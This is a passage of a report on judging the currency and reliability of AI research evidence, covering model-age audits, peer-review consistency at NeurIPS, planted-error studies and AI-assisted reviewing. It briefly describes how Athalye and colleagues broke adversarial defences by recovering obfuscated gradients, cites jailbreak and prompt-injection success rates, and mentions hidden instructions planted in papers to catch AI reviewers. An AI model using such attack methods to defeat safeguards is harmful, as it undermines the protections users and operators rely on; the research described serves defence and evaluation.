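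The asterisk can still prompt readers to ask what the company gains if people believe the claim. The answer is very different for a system card that reports a serious failure and for one that concludes a model is safe to release.

### Acting on a warning and acting on a reassurance

Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime. A company that reads a worrying preprint faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Simple arithmetic helps, as the invented figures below illustrate.

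Suppose a preprint warns that a company's chatbot is causing a harm that costs 10 units a month. The company's engineers think there is a 60% chance that the preprint is right. Review will take eight months and, for simplicity, will settle the question. Until then, a temporary fix costing 20 units would prevent the harm. If the warning is right, eight months of harm would cost 80 units, so the expected benefit of acting now is:

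0.60 × 10 × 8 = 48 units

The fix costs 20 units, less than its expected benefit, so the company should make it without waiting for the review. This holds even if the company thinks the preprint is probably wrong, as long as the chance that the preprint is right is above 25%. If the review took only three months, the expected benefit would fall to 18 units and waiting would be slightly better.

Now suppose that a different preprint reports that one of the chatbot's safeguards is unnecessary. Removing it would save 2 units a month, or 16 over the same eight months. If the preprint is wrong, removal will lead to a failure that costs 100 units. With the same 60% chance that the finding is right, there is a 40% chance of error:

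0.40 × 100 = 40 units of expected loss, against 16 units saved

The company should keep the safeguard. Removing it is worthwhile only if the finding is more than 84% likely to be right.

Two preprints of equal quality can therefore justify opposite decisions. A warning needs less evidence than a reassurance when, as here, a needless precaution costs much less than a missing one. If the fix cost 60 units instead of 20, the company would need to be more than 75% sure the warning was right. A fix can also do harm, as when a filter that blocks questions about poisons turns away a parent whose child has swallowed something. Alarming preprints are easy to produce, and if a warning has only a 10% chance of being right, spending 20 units on the fix brings an expected benefit of 8. A company that reacted to every such warning would waste most of the money it spent on fixes.

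Nobody can measure the 60% exactly, but the company only has to decide whether a finding passes the 25% or 84% threshold. A preprint with clear methods, openly stated limitations and a few serious outside readers may well pass 25%. A single unreviewed study will rarely pass 84% unless the company can repeat the test on its own chatbot or a second team has found the same thing.

Who makes a claim also affects how likely it is to be true. If Transformer's informants are right that good news gets through a company's internal checks more easily than bad news, a company's reassurances deserve more doubt from the start. Its warnings can also serve its interests. Transformer argues that AI companies use talk of catastrophe to present themselves as the responsible builders of a dangerous technology. That motive better explains sweeping statements about future AI than an admission that the company's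 own product failed a particular test.

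## The case for dating every claim and rechecking it

Peer review and careful reading help establish whether a finding was right when it was published. Advocates of dating and rechecking every claim care more about whether a finding still holds for the models now in use. On this view, a careful preprint about the current model can be better evidence than a journal article about a model replaced a year ago.

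### An audit of 40 publications

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 publications that had each tested at least one named generative AI model. The 25 journal articles, 14 preprints and one OpenAI report appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026. Iacono chose them to cover a wide range of tasks, from medical diagnosis and exam marking to programming.

For each publication, Iacono counted the days from the public release of the newest model tested to the date the publication appeared. This "model age" makes some studies look more current than they are, because it ignores the older models they tested.

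The median model age was 281 days overall, 395 days for the journal articles and 56 days for the preprints. In Iacono's table of individual results, 11 of the 14 preprints included a model less than 200 days old, compared with 5 of the 25 journal articles. Authors can do little about this. For example, a journal accepted a dental exam study three days before publishing it, but the study's newest model was already about 287 days old. Preprints can also be out of date. In three that appeared on 15 July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old.

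In 35 of the 40 publications, at least one of the model families tested already had a newer model. This figure overstates how outdated the findings are, since researchers sometimes include old models on purpose for comparison, and a successor may behave much like its predecessor.

Only seven publications gave a precise identifier, such as a dated model snapshot. The others used names such as ChatGPT or GPT-4o, which can cover several versions. Even a correct product name may not identify the model that answered. Iacono notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could pass requests to a different model, Opus 4.8, when they triggered its safeguards. A researcher who sent dangerous questions to Fable 5 might therefore have been measuring Opus 4.8.

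Only three publications clearly repeated some or all of their tests on a successor model. One of them, a study of ChatGPT's advice about a type of prolonged seizure, tested ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023 and 2024, then added GPT-4o and GPT-5 in August 2025, the month it was published. Iacono did not record whether the conclusions still held after these retests, so the audit measures how old the evidence was but not how often it had become wrong with age.

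The sample has serious limits, most of which Iacono acknowledges. Iacono chose the publications by hand, without a fixed search, and coded them without a second coder. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, suggested candidates, checked dates and drafted passages over two days, though Iacono opened the sources and made the decisions. All 40 publications tested an OpenAI model. Sixteen concern medicine or dentistry, and none was designed to measure deception or jailbreaks, which are tricks for making a model break its rules. Fourteen of the 25 journal articles come from a single journal, Scientific Reports, so the 395-day median may not be typical of journals. The audit has no separate category for conference papers, the main reviewed literature in machine learning. Larger audits of model age give a better idea of how common the problem is.

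### Four types of claim

Iacono recommends updating individual claims instead of whole papers, because claims in the same paper can become outdated at different rates. The table gives Iacono's four types, with invented examples from AI safety.

| Type of claim | Example | When it is likely to change | Minimum that Iacono asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | "AI models cannot carry out a cyberattack unaided." | After a major new model or a change in the test set-up | Model details, dated wording, a note on newer models and, if the conclusion may change, a small retest |
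| Behaviour of a deployed system | "The chatbot refuses 97% of requests for weapons instructions." | After a change in the product, its policies or the way users reach it | The full configuration, any refusals and rerouting observed, and a review trigger |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | "Models are easier to trick when an attacker spreads a request over several messages." | Hard to predict; the pattern may persist even if the score changes | A retest of typical failures, and a statement of which mechanism should carry over |
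| Effects on people and institutions | "Staff stop reading a monitor's alerts after a month of false alarms." | Often slowly | Model details, and an assessment of whether the effect depends on the model's abilities or design |

OpenAI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, illustrate the first type. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 74.9%, though the test set-up also changed, so the new model may not account for the whole gain. Anyone who had written that AI models fail most of these problems would have needed to correct the sentence.

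Many of the claims that product teams rely on, such as reported refusal rates and filter scores, can become outdated overnight without a new model, because a company can adjust a filter or an instruction behind the same product name. Someone who watches only for model releases will miss such changes.

The classification is a proposal, and Iacono has not tested whether two people would put the same claim in the same row. Safety claims often fit more than one row. For example, "This monitor catches sabotage" may describe both a lasting mechanism and a score on one model.

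### Six reporting practices

Iacono proposes that authors do the following:

1. State which type of claim the paper makes, since this determines how much updating it needs.
2. Publish "Model Facts", including the exact model version, the dates of the tests, the instructions and tools the model had, and how the researchers gained access to it.
3. Add a note when a journal accepts the paper, listing important model releases since the tests and the conclusions they might affect.
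4. Plan a small retest on a successor model if the main claim is both important and likely to change.
5. Leave the original analysis intact and publish updates as dated additions, including results that weaken the conclusion.
6. Set a review trigger, such as a new model in the same family or the retirement of the tested one, and write about results in dated language.

Iacono calls the small retest in the fourth practice a sentinel bridge. Researchers choose a few cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as difficult questions, borderline results and safety-critical failures, and run only those on the new model. A company that had tried 2,000 attacks on its old chatbot might pick 50 that had nearly succeeded. It would have to compare the new results with the old model's results on the same 50, because hard cases will score worse than the full set even if nothing has changed. Iacono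 doesn't say how many cases to use, and it isn't yet known whether a small bridge reliably predicts the result of a full rerun.

Dated language costs almost nothing. In their summary of findings, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, wrote that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts "can still bypass safeguards around half of the time". The dates are in the caption of a chart five pages later, where somebody quoting the summary could easily miss them. A dated version would read:

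*Developers' figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 indicate that prompt-injection attacks, which use specially designed inputs to get round safeguards, succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts shortly after a model's release.*

The longer sentence will still be true in five years. It also makes clear that the figures came from developers and that a company using a newer model needs newer ones. But it reports something like an average, since success rates fell over the period, and a company choosing a model would want the result for that snapshot.

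Iacono followed the same advice by adding a currency statement to the audit. The statement gives the cut-off date, names two Google models that appeared afterwards and explains why they don't affect the results. The next review is due by 17 July 2027, or sooner if Iacono enlarges the sample or important new evidence appears.

### How medicine keeps its reviews current

Medical findings also go out of date, though more slowly. Doctors rely on systematic reviews, which collect the trials of a treatment and often combine their results. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) examined 100 reviews published from 1995 to 2005 and measured how long they lasted before they needed an update. It used survival analysis, a method developed for studying how long patients live, which can include reviews that were still current when the study ended.

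A review's survival ended when new evidence produced a signal for updating. There was a signal if adding new trials changed whether a main result was statistically significant, or changed the size of the effect by at least half. Other signals included new information about harm and new caveats that would affect doctors' decisions. The median survival was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews had a signal within two years, and 7% already had one when they were published.

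Delays before publication explain part of this. Within a year of publication, 15% of the reviews had a signal, but only 4% had one within a year of their last search for trials. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* gives a median of eight months between the last search and publication in a sample of 300 reviews. AI researchers could avoid some of the same ageing by checking for new models just before their papers appear, as Iacono suggests.

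The 5.5-year figure doesn't transfer to AI, though. A new trial of a drug adds to the evidence from older trials, which still counts. Replacing an AI model is like changing the drug but keeping its name, so researchers can't simply pool the old results with the new ones.

Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical research, recommended updating each review every two years. *The global stock of research evidence relevant to health systems policymaking* found that only 30% of the 501 Cochrane reviews it examined were up to date by that standard.

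The alternative is to watch for signs that a particular review needs updating. Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues developed a system for doing this and tried it on 24 reviews produced for a US health agency (*A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews*, 2013). Defining the signs in advance helps. Shojania (2007), for example, counted a new trial as pivotal if it was at least three times as large as the largest earlier one, or if one of five leading medical journals had published it. An AI company could similarly recheck a claim whenever someone publishes a much larger test of it.

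Living reviews take this further by repeatedly searching for new studies, and living guidelines do the same for advice to doctors. Australia's Stroke Foundation was one of the first organisations to produce living guidelines. The evaluation *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?* used interviews and a survey, and found that both developers and users considered the approach workable. Of the users surveyed, 69% said they trusted the guidelines more and 66% said they were more likely to follow them. These answers don't establish that patients received better care. The developers had more work than before and couldn't predict when it would arrive.

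Most of the cost of rechecking is labour. According to *Systematic online living evidence summaries*, an update can take as much effort as the original review. When a review of animal research on nerve pain was updated after three years, there were 11,000 new publications to screen.

A living review also depends on new experiments. If nobody has rerun a jailbreak test on the latest model, searching every month won't produce a result for it. Iacono's 40 publications included only three clear reruns, so a living review of AI safety would often have little new evidence about older claims.

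### The International AI Safety Report's Key Updates

The International AI Safety Report has tried a compromise between annual and continual updating by publishing two Key Updates, which are shorter than the full editions. They came out on 15 October and 25 November 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). In the foreword to the October update, Bengio wrote that AI was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, with significant changes over months and sometimes weeks.

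That update covered new AI abilities and their consequences for biological risk, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI systems. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, gave examples of changes since January. The best systems' score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from experts in more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. Several companies had also released models with extra protection because they could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. A policymaker who relied only on the January edition would have missed both developments.

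The November update covered safeguards and risk management, including ways to train models to resist attacks and to monitor what they do. The researchers compiled both updates from other people's findings and published them as separate documents, so readers could still consult the January 2025 text to see what the team had concluded at the time. Iacono recommends a similar practice for individual papers.

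The reports also show that a date is not always enough. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems could complete programming and reasoning tasks that take a person more than two hours. In the February 2026 edition, they gave a figure of about half an hour for programming tasks. The figures differ because the October one was for tasks that systems completed half the time, while the February one was for tasks they could complete reliably. Anyone quoting either figure needs to include the success rate as well as the date.

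The team does not appear to have issued a Key Update in 2026. *Second key update* (2025), an Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources page last revised in June 2026, lists only the two from 2025. The first Key Update came about nine months after the January 2025 edition, and the February 2026 edition is now ten months old. By the team's own reasoning, parts of the February edition are probably already out of date.

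### Cost, false alarms and flawed studies

Critics of constant updating can point out that in medicine it seldom changes a review's conclusion. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010, of which 293 had an update by June 2017. Of these, 204 included a combined statistical result for the main outcome. Only 8 of the 204 (about one in 25) changed their conclusion, and 111 added no new trials to that result. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites a similar range of 3% to 9% from earlier research. Shojania and colleagues found signals in 57% of their reviews, partly because they counted important new evidence that might not change the conclusion.

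Rechecking a claim about AI is more likely to change the conclusion if the model is new, but nobody can recheck everything. Iacono's classification helps in deciding what to recheck, because the claims that go out of date fastest are often the quickest to recheck. A company can rerun an automated refusal test in hours, whereas a study of how staff respond to alerts might take months but stay useful for longer. Dangerous-capability tests by human experts are an exception, because they are expensive and a new model can quickly make them out of date. It makes sense to repeat these tests when a company is about to release a new model or give an existing one more freedom, rather than at fixed intervals.

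Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose that a filter blocks 95% of a certain kind of attack and that its operator tests it with 50 attacks every three months. On average, 2.5 attacks will get through. By chance alone, four or more will get through in about 24% of tests, which makes the filter look as though it has slipped to 92% or lower. The probability of at least one such scare in a year of four tests is:

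1 − 0.76⁴ ≈ 0.67, or about two in three

An operator who changed the filter after every alarming result would often be reacting to chance. One remedy is to decide beforehand that only seven or more successful attacks count as a warning. That happens by chance in about 1% of tests, or 5% of years. With this stricter rule, however, a small retest can miss a modest decline. If a new model cut the true blocking rate to 80%, a single test would detect the drop about 90% of the time. If the rate fell only to 90%, which still means twice as many successful attacks, the test would detect it just 23% of the time. When the result is doubtful, the operator should run a larger test before changing anything.

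Rechecking does not fix a badly designed study. Suppose researchers count every answer that contains "I can't help" as a refusal, including answers that go on to give the dangerous instructions. If they repeat this test on each new model, their refusal rates will be up to date, but every one will be too high. The figures may look more trustworthy because they are consistent.

Iacono accepts this and suggests dividing the work. Authors would post a dated preprint with their code and add retests as new models appeared, while journal reviewers examined the study's design and the conclusions meant to last. Reviewers could then take their time without delaying the latest figures. But this would require enough reviewers who understand how to test AI models, and Iacono did not measure whether they exist in sufficient numbers.

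## How many errors peer review catches

People who rely only on peer-reviewed work assume that reviewers stop a good share of wrong results, while people who judge preprints on their merits suspect that review catches fewer. Machine learning has unusually good evidence on part of this dispute, because NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two committees and compared their decisions.

### Two committees, the same papers

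In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two committees judge each one. Authors answered each set of reviews separately. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that one committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with about five times as many papers and didn't tell the committees. The table combines the 2014 results with the 2021 results from *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

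| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

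The two committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers (23.0%). They agreed on most of the others because both rejected most papers. But they made only 401 acceptances between them, and in the same 203 cases (50.6%) the other committee had rejected the paper.

The random figure assumes that each committee accepted 22.7% of papers by lottery, in which case they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. The real committees disagreed less often, but their result is still closer to a lottery than to full agreement. The conference's growth doesn't seem to have made the process less consistent, at least up to 2021.

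The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or "spotlights", the conference's marks of distinction, and only three papers were on both lists. A reader who gives extra weight to a spotlight paper is therefore relying mostly on one committee's preferences.

The experiment may overstate the disagreement a little, because some authors wrote careful replies only to the committee that already liked their paper. In 50 cases, they replied only to that committee.

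### Disagreement and missed errors

None of this measures how many errors reviewers miss. According to ICLR's organisers, reviewers judge whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether the finding is new and important. The organisers call the second judgement entirely subjective, so two committees can both accept a paper's results and still disagree about whether they are new or important.

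Much of the disagreement at NeurIPS was probably of this kind. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. In 2021 the chairs asked the senior reviewers who had handled disputed papers what had happened, and 48% of their multiple-choice answers described a borderline paper with no real disagreement.

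Even perfect agreement between two committees wouldn't show that they choose good papers. Cortes and Lawrence point out that both could simply accept the papers with the most references.

In some of the 2021 disagreements, however, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The chairs accepted any disputed paper unless it had a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. They rejected four papers on that ground, each of which one committee had been ready to publish. This is equivalent to about 1% of the 401 acceptances. The true rate must be at least as high, since this method reveals a flaw only when one of the two committees notices it.

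### Errors planted on purpose

A more direct test is to put known errors into a paper and count how many the reviewers report. In the largest trial of this kind, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three test papers, each with nine major errors of method, to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. On average, reviewers found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%, and training made little difference.

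Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at the University of Oxford, objects to this kind of count. In an earlier BMJ experiment with about 300 reviewers, including Greenhalgh, nobody found more than five of the eight planted errors. Greenhalgh saw that the paper was beyond repair, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but the editors never asked. A reviewer who stops after three fatal flaws protects readers just as well as one who lists all eight errors.

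Some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they found a fatal flaw, but this can't explain the whole shortfall. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did, even though they had found no fatal flaw that would make them stop early. Fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection noticed that the trial had allocated patients to treatments in a biased way, which was the error that reviewers overall caught most often.

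There is much less evidence of this kind for machine learning. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. This result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish the usual rate, because reviewers might do much better with other flaws.

Another approach is to look for errors in papers that have already passed review. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The NeurIPS average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

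Most of these mistakes are minor, but 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one that might change how a reader understands or uses the results. One ICLR paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The checker caught 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers planted to test it.

These figures measure only the errors that got through review, not how many reviewers removed, because Bianchi and colleagues didn't run the checker on rejected papers or on the same papers before review. They also leave out design faults, such as a test that doesn't measure what the researchers think it measures, and those may matter more for safety research.

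### Preprints and their published versions

If reviewers correct many errors, published papers should differ from their preprints. Most studies that have checked this are biomedical. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* compares the preprint and journal versions of 119 trials. The two versions differed substantially for 54.6% of the trials, and 27.7% reported different results for the main outcome, but only two trials (1.7%) changed their conclusion.

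*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* gives a much higher figure. Of 139 studies with more than one version, 24% changed the conclusion in the abstract. The sample includes successive versions of the same preprint, which authors can revise without hearing from a journal, so reviewers can't have prompted all of these changes.

*An evaluation of the preprints* examined 60 preprints from the start of the 2022 mpox outbreak and reports that 42% of the published abstracts highlighted different results than the preprints had. Authors had usually added results rather than removed them. Some part of the methods had changed in 73% of the studies.

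On this evidence, journal review usually changes a preprint's details but not its conclusion. That could mean that the preprints were mostly right, or that reviewers missed their errors. The comparisons also leave out preprints that no journal published, and reviewers may be most useful in filtering out some of those.

The figures are only a rough guide to AI research. These scientists were writing in an emergency and may have revised more than usual as new patients and data came in. Conferences also leave less time for changes than journals do, and AI researchers may post a preprint after the reviews arrive, so that it already contains the reviewers' corrections. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* cites one comparison that included arXiv papers, but that comparison measured how similar the texts were. Adding the word "not" can reverse a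 finding while barely changing the similarity score.

### Nine accepted defences

Some flaws are very hard for reviewers to find just by reading a paper. An image classifier may mistake a cat for a lorry after someone alters the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences against such changes, and ICLR accepted several for its 2018 conference. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine of them in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and found that seven relied on the same weakness.

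To fool a classifier, an attacker usually calculates its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker then changes the pixels that matter most. The seven defences disrupted this calculation, for example by passing the image through a step that has no usable gradient, or by adding randomness. This made the usual attacks fail, although images that would fool the classifier still existed.

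Athalye and colleagues recovered the gradient directions. Where a step had no usable gradient, they substituted a smooth approximation of that step, and where a defence was random, they averaged over many random outcomes. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

The original papers could have reported their own tests accurately and still have been wrong about how secure their defences were. Finding such an error meant inventing and running a new attack, which reviewers don't usually do. Athalye and colleagues posted their results as a preprint in February 2018, before the conference, and ICML accepted the paper later that year. In the meantime, a company that read only reviewed work could have chosen one of the broken defences without seeing any warning. Researchers have since broken many published defences for language models as well.

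### Reviewing in 2025 and 2026

Most of this evidence predates the recent sharp rise in submissions. ICLR's fact sheet lists 11,603 submissions for 2025 and 19,525 for 2026, an increase of 68%, while the number of reviewers grew by only 18%. ICLR 2027 has about 60,000 submissions. ICML submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

ICLR's organisers say a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have enough qualified people to review every submission. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author who was qualified to review. For 2027, the organisers limited each author to 20 papers, and to one if nobody on the author list is a qualified reviewer.

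Some reviewers now use AI to write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which specialises in detecting AI-written text, judged that 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Скандал в света на ИИ*, a Bulgarian newspaper report. Such detectors make mistakes. ICLR (2026) ran two detectors on every review and alerted the senior reviewers only when both flagged a review as entirely AI-written. The conference had a worse problem when somebody leaked the names of authors and reviewers midway through the discussion period, and threats and attempts at collusion followed. The organisers stopped the discussion and reset the scores to what they had been before the authors replied.

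ICML 2026 tried two policies. One banned language models from reviewing, and the other allowed them for understanding a paper or polishing a review but not for judging the work. The organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers that told AI models to use telltale phrases. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that they then rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 reviewers who had broken the rules. NeurIPS used the same method this year, and The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes a reviewer who at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden instructions.

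Kim and colleagues used the two ICML policies for a randomised trial. Committees accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the looser rule, so the choice of policy made almost no difference to the decisions. The trial doesn't show that AI reviewing is harmless, because nobody measured how many errors either group caught. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban also admitted using a language model anyway, which makes the comparison less clear.

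Reviewers have also accepted papers that cite work that doesn't exist. GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, examined 4,841 of the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports at least 53 such papers. Either count is about 1% of the papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented citations at three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

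An invented reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked up that source, though this takes only a minute. The paper's experiments may still be correct. ICLR now searches for invented references automatically, and people check each flagged reference by hand before the conference rejects a paper.

### Whether AI reviewers catch more

AI might also make review better. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions of information. This is discouraging for safety research, where the problem is often an unpublished protocol or threshold. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we don't know how many the best system raised.

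AI peer reviewers vary widely in how many errors they catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 180 errors planted in machine learning papers and 177 in astrophysics papers. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Two freely downloadable systems tuned for machine learning caught less than 3% of the errors in the machine learning papers.

These scores look much better than the BMJ reviewers' 30%, but the comparison isn't fair because the papers and errors were different. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a survey about the AI reviews that AAAI gave its authors. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that authors and committee members thought the AI reviews were better than the human ones at finding technical errors, but also more likely to contain errors of their own. About half of the committee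 members who answered (49.4%) said the AI had overlooked something that a human would probably have caught, which is a good reason to use both kinds of review.

### STOC's new rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules more than most conferences have. Its organisers say that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem. They expected more submissions, including more mediocre ones, and talks by people who can't answer basic questions about their own results. The table lists the rules for 2027 and the reasons STOC gives for them in *Explaining the New Policies*.

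| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Each author may submit at most five papers. | The committee needs time for proper discussion. |
| Authors' names are visible to reviewers. | Authors should stand behind their work, and it is easier to find reviewers without a conflict of interest. |
| Submissions are public. | Authors are less likely to send unfinished drafts, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality. |
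| An author must explain the paper in a video. | The committee can see whether the authors understand the result. |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. | AI can help authors with research and help reviewers check proofs and earlier work. |

The cap did not keep submissions down. STOC received about 800 in each of the past two years, and its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. The committee will announce its decisions in February, so nobody knows yet whether the other rules help.

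Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor video talk alone, without considering its technical merits. A correct proof can therefore be rejected if its authors can't explain it, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers found an error.

### What "peer reviewed" tells a reader

How much review improves the odds depends on the kind of error. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 20 of every 100 submissions contain a serious error, that three reviewers read each paper, and that the conference rejects a paper if any of them notices the error. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing, about the BMJ rate, the number of flawed papers that get through is:

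20 × 0.7³ ≈ 7

Those 7 are among 87 surviving papers, so review usefully cuts the share with a serious error from 20% to 8%. But if each reviewer has only a 1 in 79 chance of catching an error, as in the machine learning experiment, about 19 of the 20 flawed papers get through and the share hardly changes. This calculation assumes that reviewers miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, more will survive.

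Peer review is moderate evidence against errors that a reviewer can find by reading the paper, such as an unsuitable comparison or a conclusion that goes beyond the results, but weak evidence against errors that a reviewer could find only by rerunning the experiment or attacking the defence. Reported refusal rates and filter scores are mostly open to the second kind of error, so an independent test of them is stronger evidence than peer review.

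It often helps to read the reviews themselves, which ICLR publishes, as does NeurIPS for accepted papers. On the 2021 NeurIPS form, a reviewer who chose 2 or 3 out of 5 for confidence also stated that they had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details. A paper accepted with three such reviews has had much less scrutiny than readers would expect of a peer-reviewed paper.

The absence of peer review is only weak evidence that a paper contains errors. The authors may never have submitted it, or may still be waiting for an answer. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that turned a paper away unread this autumn because the journal had too few reviewers. Even a rejection is weak evidence of error. In 2021, a second NeurIPS committee would have accepted about one in seven of the papers that the first rejected. The reasons for a rejection are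 more informative, and ICLR publishes them with the paper. If a reviewer identified an error in the main result and the current preprint still contains it, nobody should rely on that result until the authors have answered the point.

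## How quickly results about AI models go out of date

A paper can mislead readers once companies have replaced the model it tested, even if reviewers removed every error. The case for dating every claim depends on how often this happens and how much the newer models differ. Four studies from 2026 give estimates based on thousands of papers. None sampled AI safety research specifically, so their figures are only a guide to the field.

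### Evaluation lag and capability gap

There are two ways to measure how far behind a result is. Evaluation lag is a length of time:

evaluation lag = publication date − release date of the newest model tested

Iacono's audit of 40 publications used this measure under the name "model age". The capability gap is a difference in ability when the tests took place:

capability gap = best available model's score − tested model's score

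The scores usually come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

A paper can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and the cheaper Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day in March 2024. Opus scores 126.5 on the index and Sonnet 119.8. If two teams had each tested one of these models later that month and published on the same day, their papers would have had the same evaluation lag. But the Opus paper would have had no capability gap, because Opus was then the best model available, while the Sonnet paper would have had a gap of 6.7 points.

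### A gap of about ten points

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is the largest audit of the capability gap. The figures here come from its September 2026 version; the first appeared in May. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, and found 112,303 candidate papers on language models published from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that had tested named models on a practical task, such as diagnosis or programming, and reported a numerical result. When a paper covered several models, they counted only the highest-scoring one, which favours the paper.

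Among the 12,668 papers for which a gap could be calculated, the median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. The best available models improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models in published papers improved about two-thirds as fast.

The gap varied widely around the median. About 17% of the papers had no gap because they tested the best model available. But 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 tested nothing better than GPT-3.5, though many of them named the model only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treated as a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023.

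### Why the estimates range from 2 to 15 points

Calculating a gap requires the date of the tests, which only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. For the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

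The table shows how much the median depends on such choices. The right-hand column converts points into months at 14 points a year, the pace of the best models since September 2024.

| Assumption | Median gap in points | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
| Tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 | 13 |
| Tests took place 90 days earlier | 12.63 | 11 |
| Tests took place 180 days earlier (the headline figure) | 10.45 | 9 |
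| Tests took place 270 days earlier | 7.74 | 7 |
| Tests took place 365 days earlier | 3.83 | 3 |
| Only papers that state the date | 3.52 | 3 |
| 180 days earlier, and "ChatGPT" means the best model then available in ChatGPT | 2.21 | 2 |

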